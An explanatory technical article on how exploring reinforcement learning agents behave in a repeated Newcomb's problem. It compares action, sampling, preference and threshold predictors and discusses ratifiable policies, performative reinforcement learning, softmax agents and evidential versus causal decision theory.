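# What exploring learning agents do on Newcomb's problem

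## Newcomb's problem as a repeated task for a learning agent

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. If it expected one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it expected two-boxing, it left that box empty. The chooser knows all of this except the forecast itself. With M for the million and K for the thousand, there are four possible payouts:

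| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

The dominance argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the predictor has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the chooser can't change which. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case, so the chooser should take both. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) formalizes this argument with two hidden states, "empty" and "full", and an action that yields $1,000 more in each. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a review of readers' letters for Martin Gardner's column, Nozick stressed that two-boxers don't expect to outwit the predictor. They expect to get only $1,000 and still think that taking both boxes is best. He supported them with the parallel case of a man who may have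 inherited a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. Nozick thought it would be absurd for the man to give up graduate school for baseball to make it less likely that he has the gene, because his career choice is evidence about the gene but has no effect on it.

The expected-value argument for one-boxing weights each payout by its probability given the choice. Suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whichever action the chooser takes. One-boxing is then worth qM on average, and two-boxing is worth (1 − q)M + K. At q = 0.99, that is $990,000 against $11,000 (own calculation). One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever q exceeds (M + K)/2M, which is 0.5005. Many of the letter-writers had found this cutoff themselves. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing. Most of the rest rejected the set-up or proposed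 ways to cheat.

### The repeated task

Both arguments are for someone who knows the rules and chooses once. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that improves its behaviour by trial and reward, can face the same boxes in a very different position. It plays many rounds, and each round runs as follows:

1. The predictor makes a forecast and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
2. The agent takes one box or both.
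3. The agent receives the payout as a number, its reward r, and learns nothing else about the round.
4. The agent adjusts its estimates, and the next round begins with fresh boxes.

Nobody tells the agent that there is a predictor or what the boxes might hold. It has two options and a record of what each has paid. Researchers call this kind of task a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A choice in one round affects later rounds only through what the agent learns from it and how it then behaves, so the agent has no reputation to build up.

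Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, set up a version of this task in which underwater robots decide whether to repair an oil leak. Repairing the leak corresponds to one-boxing, and costs replace the prizes. The robots start with no knowledge of the problem's structure and learn from payouts over 10,000 rounds. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagined an earlier version with a human player, who has faced the two boxes twenty thousand times and has found a note from the predictor in the opaque box each time.

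The change of position matters for the dominance argument, which compares two payouts from the same pair of boxes. The learner sees only one of those payouts in each round, so it cannot observe that two-boxing pays K more. It can only compare its payouts from the rounds when it one-boxed with its payouts from the rounds when it two-boxed.

### Policies, action values and exploration

The agent's *policy* is the probability it assigns to each action. Newcomb's problem has two actions, so a single number p, the probability of one-boxing, describes the policy. An agent with p = 1 always one-boxes, an agent with p = 0 always two-boxes, and an agent with p in between randomizes between the two.

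An *action value*, written Q, is the agent's estimate of an action's average reward, based on the rounds in which the agent took that action. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who learns on the job which of several treatments works best. Outcomes vary from patient to patient, so the doctor needs many trials to estimate a treatment's true average result closely. In Newcomb's problem, the agent keeps two such estimates, Q(one-box) and Q(two-box). The action with the higher estimate is its *preferred action*, which textbooks also call the greedy action.

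After each round the agent updates the estimate for the action it took and leaves the other alone:

Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one reward moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.1 and Q(one-box) is $400,000. If the agent one-boxes and finds the million, the new estimate is 0.9 × $400,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $460,000. If the box is empty, the estimate drops to $360,000 (own calculation). Q(two-box) does not change in either case. A constant α gives more weight to recent rewards. At α = 0.1, a reward has lost more than half its weight after the agent has taken the same action seven more times. An agent that wants a plain average can set α to 1/n on the nth trial of an action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a longer rule with an extra term for future rewards. In a bandit task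 where only the current round counts, that term is zero and the rule is the same as the one above.

An agent that always took its preferred action could get stuck on the first action it tried and never learn what the other one pays. Suppose both estimates start at zero and the agent two-boxes in the first round. It collects at least $1,000, so Q(two-box) rises to at least $100 while Q(one-box) is still zero. Two-boxing never pays less than $1,000, so its estimate stays above zero and the agent two-boxes forever, even if every one-boxing round would have paid $1 million. Suppose instead that the agent one-boxes first and finds the box full. Q(one-box) jumps to $100,000, and the agent never tries two-boxing, because even a long run of empty boxes would only shrink Q(one-box) towards zero without reaching it (own calculation).

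The usual remedy is *ε-greedy exploration*. In each round the agent takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε, the *exploration rate*. So p is 1 − ε while the agent prefers one-boxing and ε while it prefers two-boxing. At ε = 0.05, an agent with a settled preference still takes the other action about 500 times in 10,000 rounds, so it keeps getting data for both estimates.

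The update rule treats a reward from an exploratory round exactly like any other, so that what the agent learns by exploring informs its ordinary choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers an agent that could tell when it was about to explore. Such an agent could treat those rounds as a separate case and ignore them when making ordinary choices. Since exploration may be the only source of data on some actions, the agent might then never learn about those actions.

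Authors define ε differently. Bell and colleagues use it as above, for the probability that an agent with two actions takes the one it does not prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and in the robot experiment by Meyer and colleagues, ε is the probability that the agent picks an action at random. If both actions are equally likely to be picked, half of the random picks are the preferred action, so the agent takes the other action with probability ε/2. The robots' ε of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to an ε of 0.05 in the sense used here. Authors also differ on whether ε stays fixed. Bell and colleagues normally let it shrink towards zero, but several of their results require the agent to try every action infinitely often.

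With these pieces in place, it is possible to say when each action looks better to the learner. Write P(full | one-box) for the share of one-boxing rounds in which the opaque box was full, and P(full | two-box) for the same share among two-boxing rounds. If these shares hold steady, the estimates tend towards

Q(one-box) ≈ M × P(full | one-box)

Q(two-box) ≈ M × P(full | two-box) + K

One-boxing therefore has the higher estimate when P(full | one-box) − P(full | two-box) is greater than K/M, or one in a thousand (own calculation). So the agent will come to prefer one-boxing even if the box is full only slightly more often when it one-boxes. If the two shares are equal, the estimate for two-boxing is higher by exactly K, as in the dominance argument.

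The same ratio appears in work on the one-shot problem. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) asks which theory of choice would earn people more if a policy-maker could get everyone to adopt it. In his model, a theory that recommends two-boxing earns more only if switching people to it from a one-boxing theory raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than K/M. This increase is a causal effect of how people decide, whereas the learner has only a correlation in its own record of play, so the two quantities can differ. But both depend on what the forecast responds to, which the phrase "a highly accurate predictor" doesn't specify.

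### The claim and the four predictors

The claim being tested is that an agent will learn to two-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem if it learns action values from rewards and keeps exploring.

Published work supports this, at least for one kind of predictor. Bell and colleagues prove that agents of this type can settle only on a ratifiable policy (one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows it), and in their version of the problem the only such policy is to two-box. *Embedded Agency* gives a less formal argument, that an exploratory action shows what happens when the agent does something *unpredictably*, and the same action may have different consequences when done regularly. Its example is an applicant for a security job, who might profit from a single unforeseeable theft even though no interviewer would hire a known thief. By the same reasoning, an agent that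 two-boxes at random might find the opaque box full.

Whether it does find the box full depends on the predictor. Four kinds matter here:

- An *action predictor* forecasts the action that the agent actually takes, exploratory or not.
- A *sampling predictor* knows the agent's policy and draws its own independent sample from it, so that it fills the box with probability p.
- A *preference predictor* forecasts only the agent's preferred action and cannot foresee exploration.
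- A *threshold predictor* fills the box only if the agent's probability of one-boxing reaches a set level.

Authors have called quite different predictors on this list accurate. Leslie's player often chose as randomly as he could, and the predictor still foresaw every choice, which makes it an action predictor without error. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also describes a "perfect" predictor, but this one reads the agent's policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. If the prediction is drawn independently of the agent's choice, it is right only half the time against an agent that one-boxes with probability 1/2 (own calculation). Bell and colleagues also let the reward depend on the policy. They acknowledge that in most versions of the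 problem the predictor forecasts the action and the chooser cannot randomise unpredictably, but they consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

In Nozick's original problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the chooser will rely on some random event. An ε-greedy agent relies on a random event in every round. Read literally, the rule makes the predictor a threshold predictor with its level at p = 1, so an agent that never stops exploring would never receive the million.

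A predictor's success rate does not show which kind of predictor it is either. Suppose an agent prefers one-boxing and explores at ε = 0.05, so that p = 0.95. An error-free action predictor is right in every round. A preference predictor always expects one-boxing and is right in 95% of rounds. A threshold predictor with its level at 0.9 always fills the box for this agent, so it is also right in 95% of rounds. A sampling predictor is right when its draw matches the agent's, which happens in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of rounds (own calculation). An observer could fairly call all four accurate. But the preference predictor's errors all occur in exploratory rounds, and while the agent's preference lasts, those are the only rounds in which the agent learns anything about two-boxing.

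## When the predictor forecasts the action actually taken

An agent that has come to prefer one-boxing and explores at ε = 0.05 two-boxes at random about once in twenty rounds. An error-free action predictor forecasts these random choices too and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000 whenever it two-boxes and $1,000,000 whenever it one-boxes. It never gets the $1,001,000 that would make two-boxing look attractive, because that payout requires a wrong forecast.

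An agent that two-boxes in the first round would keep doing so if it never explored. With an exploration rate of ε = 0.05, it one-boxes by accident after 20 rounds on average, and the predictor foresees this and fills the box. At a learning rate of α = 0.1, that single round raises Q(one-box) from zero to $100,000, while Q(two-box) can never exceed $1,000, so the agent prefers one-boxing from then on (own calculation). The claim that exploring agents learn to two-box is therefore false for this predictor.

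### How accurate the predictor has to be

Now let the predictor make mistakes, and suppose it is right with probability a whichever action the agent takes. When the agent one-boxes, the box is full if the forecast was right. When the agent two-boxes, the box is full if the forecast was wrong. In the long run the action values are therefore

Q(one-box) = aM

Q(two-box) = (1 − a)M + K

These values match the expected values in the one-shot problem, so the cutoff is also the same. One-boxing has the higher value when a exceeds (M + K)/(2M), or 0.5005 (own calculation). *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) derives the expected values and the cutoff for a chooser who knows the predictor's accuracy. At a = 0.9, it gives $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The learner arrives at the same values without knowing a, by averaging its payoffs.

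Neither formula contains ε or p. An agent with a higher exploration rate spends more rounds on the action it does not prefer and gets more data on it, but this doesn't change which action has the higher value. The values also don't change when the agent's preference does, so switching from two-boxing to one-boxing doesn't make two-boxing more profitable.

The cutoff depends on the prizes. Neal notes that if the large prize is only ten times the small one, the cutoff is 55% accuracy. Aryal and colleagues found that their agent switched at the same accuracy with prizes of 10 and 1, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

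A predictor may also be better at forecasting one action than the other. If its accuracy is a₁ in one-boxing rounds and a₂ in two-boxing rounds, one-boxing has the higher value when a₁M > (1 − a₂)M + K, which requires the average of a₁ and a₂ to exceed 0.5005 (own calculation). Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, stated the condition as an average of two conditional reliabilities. This average differs from the share of all forecasts that come true. For example, the preference predictor that is right in 95% of rounds has an a₁ of 1 and an a₂ of 0 while the agent prefers one-boxing. Their average is 0.5, just under the cutoff, and two-boxing pays exactly K more (own calculation).

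High accuracy for each action separately can also mislead if it is measured across many different choosers. In one of Neal's examples, half of all choosers one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can't foresee their random draws, but it can tell the two groups apart, and it forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Across everyone, it is right for 80% of those who one-box and 80% of those who two-box. Yet a chooser in the first group always finds the box full, whichever way the draw goes. A learner that stayed in that group would find two-boxing worth exactly K more than one-boxing (own calculation). So a must be the predictor's accuracy for this particular agent, measured separately for each action.

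Just above the cutoff, the right preference can take a very long time to emerge. At a = 0.51 the two values are $510,000 and $491,000, but each payout is close to either zero or $1 million, so payouts have a standard deviation of about $500,000. An agent that keeps plain averages, explores at ε = 0.05 and holds the same preference throughout would need roughly 58,000 rounds before the $19,000 gap was twice its standard error. With a constant α of 0.1, the estimates never settle. Each keeps varying with a standard deviation of about $115,000, so the agent's preference keeps flipping (own calculation).

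### Why this version is an ordinary decision process

When the predictor forecasts every action, random or not, with the same fixed accuracy, the problem is, as Bell and colleagues remark in a footnote, a regular *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. What the agent receives and what happens next may involve chance, but the probabilities depend only on the current situation and the action. Newcomb's problem has just one situation, so two lines describe it completely:

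- One-boxing pays M with probability a, and nothing otherwise.
- Two-boxing pays K with probability a, and M + K otherwise.

The description no longer includes the predictor. The learner could not distinguish Newcomb's problem from a two-lever slot machine with these odds that draws each payout only after the player pulls a lever. The dominance argument relies on the predictor filling the box before the agent chooses. An agent that learns only from rewards can't detect this timing, so the timing can't influence it.

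Once the problem is an MDP, it has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, and an agent that tries each action often enough, with suitable learning rates, will learn the action values on which that policy depends. The theorem that these agents can settle only on a ratifiable policy still holds. The action values are the same under every policy, so if a is above 0.5005, one-boxing is the best action whatever the agent's policy is, and always one-boxing is the only ratifiable policy (own calculation). Two-boxing wins in the version that Bell and colleagues study because the reward for an action there also depends on the policy behind it, not because the theorem inherently favours two-boxing.

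### The oil-leak experiment

Meyer and colleagues tested learners on a problem of this kind with their underwater robots. A robot and a human in a small submarine each face a leak, and the robot's payout depends on its own choice and on a forecast of what the human will do:

| | Forecast: human repairs | Forecast: human does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robot repairs | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Robot does not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

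Not repairing saves 1,000 in either column, as two-boxing does. The paper describes p, the quantity it varies, sometimes as the chance that the partner cooperates and sometimes as the accuracy of the prediction. (This p is not the probability of one-boxing.) The difference matters. If p were simply the chance of landing in the first column, not repairing would be better by 1,000 at every value of p. But the paper computes expected utility as

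EU(repair) = −2,000p − 4,000(1 − p)

EU(no repair) = −3,000p − 1,000(1 − p)

Here a robot that doesn't repair pays 3,000 with probability p, which makes sense only if p is the probability that the forecast matches the action the robot takes. So p has the same role as a, and the forecaster is an action predictor.

The two lines are equal when −4,000 + 2,000p = −1,000 − 2,000p, which gives p = 0.75. Adding 4,000 to every payout turns the table into Newcomb's problem with M = 2,000 and K = 1,000, and the general formula (M + K)/2M then also gives 0.75 (own calculation). The cutoff is much higher than 0.5005 because the small prize is now half the large one instead of a thousandth of it.

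Two learners faced this task. One used SARSA, a standard learning rule that adds to each reward a discounted estimate of what the next action is worth. Its learning rate was α = 0.1 and its discount factor was γ = 0.9. The other kept running averages of its payouts. Both picked a random action with probability 0.1, which is an exploration rate of 0.05. Meyer and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs of 10,000 rounds at each level of accuracy. For comparison, they added an agent that calculated expected utility directly, one that always repaired, and one that never did.

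The SARSA learner settled on not repairing when accuracy was near zero and on repairing when accuracy was very high. It chose more or less at random when accuracy was around 0.75. The averaging learner behaved the same way but stayed closer to the expected-utility solution. Exploration did not push either learner towards the dominant action.

Meyer and colleagues attribute the random behaviour near 0.75 to the agent not perceiving its environment as consistent. The payoffs may offer a simpler explanation. At exactly 0.75 both actions cost 2,500 on average, so there is no better action to learn. At 0.8 repairing is better by only 200. The discount term adds the same expected amount to both action values, so it doesn't change that gap, but it makes the estimates noisier. Even if the SARSA robot repaired in every round, its estimate for repairing would fluctuate by about 570 around its average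 (own calculation). The averaging learner's errors shrink as its record grows, which would explain why it followed the expected-utility solution more closely.

Lewis had argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people do best individually by betraying each other but would both be better off cooperating, is two Newcomb problems side by side, with each prisoner's choice serving as the forecast of the other's. In the same paper, Meyer and colleagues also ran their learners on a Prisoner's Dilemma between robots, with a partner that cooperated at a fixed rate whatever the learner did. When each robot received only its own costs, the learners learned not to repair. The costs were the same as in the table above, but the partner's behaviour no longer varied with the learner's action.

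The experiment can't settle the wider claim about exploring agents, because the forecaster's accuracy is fixed throughout each run. Even if a robot went from always repairing to never repairing, the forecasts would be right just as often, in exploratory rounds as well as all others. Meyer and colleagues introduce Newcomb-like problems as cases where others know something about how an agent decides, perhaps through a statistical model. Their simulation contains no such model and instead assumes the correlation between forecast and action that the model is supposed to produce. It therefore doesn't show whether a real forecaster could maintain that correlation when the agent acts at random.

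### Foreseeing a random action

To make no errors, an action predictor needs access to both the agent's preferred action and the random draw that determines whether the agent explores.

Forecasting the action actually taken is feasible when the agent is a computer program. Programs usually take their random numbers from a *pseudo-random generator*, a deterministic procedure that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence of numbers that look random. A predictor with the agent's code, the seed and a count of the draws so far can work out the next draw exactly. It can then reconstruct the agent's estimates from past rewards and compute the action. Alternatively, it can copy the agent's entire memory at the start of the round and run the copy to see what it chooses. The copy doesn't need to know what is in the box, because the agent also chooses before it sees its reward.

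Lewis considered simulation the prime example of a predictive process, and he said the replica could be just a pattern of bits in a computer. But to forecast the action actually taken, the replica has to use the same random numbers as the agent. If the agent draws them from a physical source such as electronic noise, or the predictor has the code but not the seed, the replica will explore in different rounds from the agent and work as a sampling predictor. A predictor that predicts some exploratory rounds and misses others is between an action predictor and a preference predictor.

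The same issue arises with human choosers. Neal points out that to foresee a choice made by coin flip, a predictor would have to simulate the chooser's surroundings as well as their thoughts. Someone could instead decide by whether the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. That feels random to a person who has never done the sum, but a predictor might foresee the result if it could simulate their thinking in enough detail.

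The predictor's ability to foresee random exploration also matters for agents that reason about the problem instead of learning from rewards. *Evidential decision theory* values an action by the expected payout given that the agent takes it. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action brings about, so it accepts the dominance argument and recommends two-boxing. Suppose an evidential agent explores and knows its own policy, so the random draw is the only thing it doesn't know about its next action. If the predictor can't foresee the draw either, the action gives the agent no new evidence about the forecast. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever action the agent takes, and two-boxing is worth K more, so evidential and causal agents both two-box. If the predictor does foresee the draw, the action is still evidence about the box, however well the agent knows its policy.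 With a sufficiently accurate predictor, the evidential agent then one-boxes and the causal agent two-boxes. The learner also one-boxes, because its averages estimate the same conditional payouts that the evidential agent calculates.

In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there first, so the agent survives only by being in the other one. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows the agent's policy but not the random draw that selects its action. The best policy is then to choose each city with equal probability, which saves the agent half the time. If Death could also compute the draw, randomising would not save the agent.

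Neal argues that the two theories need not disagree when the predictor is near-perfect. He claims that only a simulation of the chooser's thoughts could predict a human that well, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the simulation would also be conscious. Choosers couldn't tell whether they were the original or the simulation. If they were the simulation, their choice would determine what went into the box, so causal decision theory would also recommend one-boxing. This argument applies only to choosers who can wonder which one they are. An ε-greedy program can't, but it still learns to one-box, provided that the predictor can predict its random draws. *Predictable Exploration* proposes meeting that condition by having agents explore with a pseudo-random source that is very easy to predict.

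## When the predictor samples from the agent's policy

A sampling predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing, whichever action the agent then takes. So while p stays fixed, one-boxing loses the advantage it had against an action predictor, whose forecast varied with the action.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) can't describe this predictor, because the payout for an action depends on how likely the agent was to take it. Bell and colleagues therefore define a *Newcomblike decision process*, or NDP. Like an MDP, it has states, actions, a discount factor for future rewards, and rules for the next state and the reward, but these rules also take the agent's policy as an input. Both rules are defined even for actions the policy never takes, so an NDP specifies what two-boxing would pay an agent that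 always one-boxes.

The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may well perform better. If the car then drives carefully every day, other drivers learn this and start cutting it off. The daily trial could not have revealed this problem, because other drivers weren't reacting to a settled habit. An ε-greedy agent runs the same kind of trial whenever it explores.

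Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has one state and smaller prizes, M = 10 and K = 5:

| | Box full (probability p) | Box empty (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 15 | 5 |

Averaging across each row gives the action values:

Q(one-box) = pM

Q(two-box) = pM + K

Two-boxing is better by K whatever p is. The policy value is the average of these two, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

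V = p × pM + (1 − p)(pM + K) = K + p(M − K)

This rises with p, so the best policy is always to one-box. With the classic prizes, the figures are as follows (own calculation):

| p | Q(one-box) | Q(two-box) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.05 | $50,000 | $51,000 | $50,950 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.95 | $950,000 | $951,000 | $950,050 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

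Two-boxing has the higher value in every row, and the values of both actions increase down the table. An agent that compares action values compares them only within a row. It gives up K each time it one-boxes, while the benefit of being likely to one-box is spread over all its rounds, including those in which it two-boxes.

Two-boxing is still better by K at every predictor accuracy if the predictor makes its draw independently of the agent's. In the experiment by Aryal and colleagues, a predictor with accuracy a forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a), and with independent draws that probability is the same for both actions. The policy value rises with p only if a exceeds (M + K)/(2M), the same cutoff as for an action predictor (own calculation). Their agent switched to one-boxing at this cutoff because it compared whole policies. With an action predictor, one-boxing also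 has the higher action value above the cutoff.

### Ratifiable policies

A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if it only takes actions that have the highest value given that policy. With a sampling predictor, two-boxing is worth K more than one-boxing whatever the policy, so any policy that sometimes one-boxes (p > 0) fails this test. Always two-boxing (p = 0) is therefore the only strongly ratifiable policy, and its value, K, is the lowest of any policy.

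The idea comes from *ratificationism* in philosophy, which holds roughly that a decision is rational only if the act it selects has the highest expected utility given that decision. Philosophers often use causal notions to separate the decision from the act. Bell and colleagues don't need causal notions for this, because in their setting the policy is the decision and the action drawn from it is the act. They leave open whether rationality requires ratifiability.

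The sampling predictor is effectively an opponent who follows the same policy as the agent. In a symmetric game against such an opponent, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a *Nash equilibrium* for both players to follow it, meaning that neither could do better by changing alone. Payoffs of 10, 0, 15 and 5 make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, whose only equilibrium is for both players to defect, which corresponds to two-boxing.

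Ratifiable policies aren't always bad. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. Bell and colleagues also give a coordination game in which the agent and an opponent with the same policy each earn 2 if both pick *a*, 1 if both pick *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always picking *a*, always picking *b*, and picking *a* with probability 1/3 are all strongly ratifiable. They earn 2, 1 and 2/3 on average (own calculation), so ratifiability doesn't identify the best policy here either.

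### Where a learner can settle

Theorem 2 in Bell and colleagues' paper connects ratifiability to learning. It has two conditions:

- The agent is *greedy in the limit*. The probability that it takes an action whose estimate is below the highest by more than any fixed margin tends to zero.
- Its estimates are *accurate in the limit*. If its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true action values under the policy it converges to.

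Under these conditions, if the agent's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the agent keeps visiting. Newcomb's problem has only one state, so two-boxing is the only possible limit.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the agent's probability of one-boxing converges to some p greater than zero. The accuracy condition implies that its estimates approach pM for one-boxing and pM + K for two-boxing. From some round onwards, the estimate for one-boxing is then at least K/2 below the estimate for two-boxing. Because the agent is greedy in the limit, its probability of one-boxing must tend to zero, which contradicts the assumption. The general proof applies the same argument to any action that is worse than the best one by some fixed amount.

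Ordinary learning rules such as Q-learning and SARSA satisfy the accuracy condition in problems where rewards change continuously with the policy. The agent must try every action infinitely often, and its learning rates for each action must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Averaging, with α = 1/n, meets the learning-rate requirement, but a constant α of 0.1 doesn't. The exploration rate must fall towards zero slowly enough that exploration never stops. A rate of 1/t in round t does this, and gives about 13 exploratory choices between the second round and the millionth (own calculation). An agent with a fixed exploration rate isn't greedy in the limit, but the argument still applies to which action it prefers. If it kept preferring one-boxing and its estimates became accurate, two-boxing would look better by K.

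Theorem 3 shows that at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. The proof pairs each policy with the policies that would be best if the environment stayed as that policy made it, then uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some policy is among its own best responses. Without continuity, there may be no strongly ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic because a predictor that can't read exact probabilities from an agent's code can estimate them by sampling.

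Both the restriction to two-boxing and the accuracy condition behind it depend on exploration continuing forever. If exploration stops, the agent may no longer have accurate values for actions it has given up, and only a weaker condition applies. A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes are equally good under that policy. Theorem 5 shows that an agent whose estimates are accurate only for the actions it keeps taking can converge only to a weakly ratifiable policy. Any policy that always takes the same action, including always one-boxing, is weakly ratifiable because it takes no other action that would have to be equally good.

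For example, suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t² in round t. By round 10, it has found the box empty whenever it two-boxed and full at least once when it one-boxed, so it prefers one-boxing. With 90% probability, it never explores again, and Q(two-box) stays at $1,000 forever while Q(one-box) climbs towards $1 million (own calculation). Exploration helped agents that started out two-boxing against an action predictor. Here, the agent keeps getting the million because it stops exploring early, before it can learn that two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

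Weak ratifiability still excludes some optimal policies. Bell and colleagues give an example in which both actions lose reward as the policy moves away from an even mixture, and one action always gives 1 more reward than the other. The best policy takes the better action with probability 0.505, but it isn't weakly ratifiable because it mixes two actions of unequal value.

### The same gap in performative reinforcement learning

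Research on systems whose deployment changes their environment makes a similar distinction. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the *performatively stable* policy, which is the best policy for the environment it brings about. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with the *performatively optimal* policy, which earns the most once the environment has responded to it. They say that all earlier methods sought the stable policy by repeated retraining. These methods hold the environment fixed as the current policy has left it, find the best policy for it, deploy the new policy and repeat.

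In Newcomb's problem, holding the environment fixed means fixing the chance that the box is full. Two-boxing is then best whatever that chance is, so one retraining step takes any policy to p = 0 (always two-boxing), and further steps leave it there. The optimal policy, p = 1 (always one-boxing), earns $999,000 more per round (own calculation). Chen and Huang note that a constant gap between stable and optimal policies was already known to be possible. Their algorithm searches for the optimal policy rather than a stable one.

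### Softmax agents

A *softmax* agent has no separate exploration step. It takes each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where the *temperature* β determines how strongly it favours the action with the higher estimate. With two actions, this gives

p = 1/(1 + e^((Q(two-box) − Q(one-box))/β))

Usually p appears on both sides of this equation, because the action values depend on it. But with a sampling predictor the difference between the values is always K, so an agent with accurate estimates has exactly one resting point:

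p = 1/(1 + e^(K/β))

At a temperature of β = $1,000, the agent one-boxes with probability p = 0.269 and earns about $269,700 per round. At β = $200, p is 0.0067 and it earns about $7,700. As the temperature falls towards zero, p falls towards zero and earnings approach $1,000. At very high temperatures, the agent chooses almost at random and earns close to $500,500, though p never reaches one half. The agent therefore earns more when its choices depend less on its own accurate estimates (own calculation).

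Chen and Huang add a bonus for randomness to the reward, with weight λ. With this bonus, the performatively stable policy in Newcomb's problem has the same formula, with λ in place of β. At λ = $1,000, the stable policy one-boxes 27% of the time, while the optimal policy one-boxes almost always (own calculation). The bonus is the same in both cases, so the stable policy's low rate of one-boxing comes from treating the box's contents as fixed.

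Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which dying in Aleppo is less bad than dying in Damascus. The only ratifiable policy, which is also optimal, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The agents reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. This suggests that softmax learners can find a ratifiable policy in practice, but this problem lacks the conflict between ratifiable and optimal policies that makes Newcomb's problem hard.

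### How long it takes to detect K

At the classic stakes, the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing is tiny compared with the noise. Suppose an agent keeps plain averages, prefers one-boxing and explores at ε = 0.01, so that p = 0.99. When it two-boxes, it gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,000 with probability 0.01. The standard deviation is M × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about $99,500. After n exploratory tries, the standard error of Q(two-box) is $99,500/√n. This falls to $1,000, the size of the advantage, after about 9,900 tries, which take 990,000 rounds at one try per hundred rounds. Reducing the standard error to half the advantage takes nearly 4 million rounds (own calculation).

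More exploration barely reduces the number of rounds needed, which is in general (M/K)² × (1 − ε), or 950,000 at ε = 0.05 and 999,000 at ε = 0.001. An agent that explores more gets more data on two-boxing, but this is almost cancelled out because the predictor also leaves the box empty more often, which makes each try noisier. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for two-boxing keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about $22,800. The agent would need a learning rate of about 0.0002 to bring that down to K (own calculation).

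The ratio of the prizes matters far more. In Bell and colleagues' version, M is only twice K, and the first exploratory round will usually be enough to make two-boxing look better, because it pays 15 while one-boxing has been paying 10. These prizes make the logic easy to see, but the incentive to two-box is much weaker at the original stakes. An agent could play hundreds of thousands of rounds of the classic problem without getting good evidence that two-boxing pays more.

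### When evidential and causal agents agree

Agents that reason about the problem can come to two-box in a similar way. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory with the *tickle defence*. It holds that a chooser who knows their own beliefs and desires well enough learns nothing more about the forecast from their choice, so evidential decision theory gives the same advice as causal decision theory. Critics have used models of deliberation to argue that the defence fails. Huttegger, who calls his proposal modest, replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that it works for some deliberative processes, and that an adequate account of rational deliberation leads to them.

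The argument requires an agent that randomises to know its own policy. Except when exploring, the agent must also choose only actions that are best given that policy, as in ratifiability. Evidential and causal agents that meet these conditions both two-box when the predictor can't foresee their random draws. Exploration keeps the evidential calculation well defined, because conditioning on an action that has probability zero is meaningless. It isn't a source of data in this argument, and a causal agent doesn't need it.

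The argument assumes that only the policy influences which action the agent takes, which is called *mixed-strategy implementability*. If the agent and predictor share a random seed, this assumption fails, because the seed links the prediction to the action even when the agent knows its policy.

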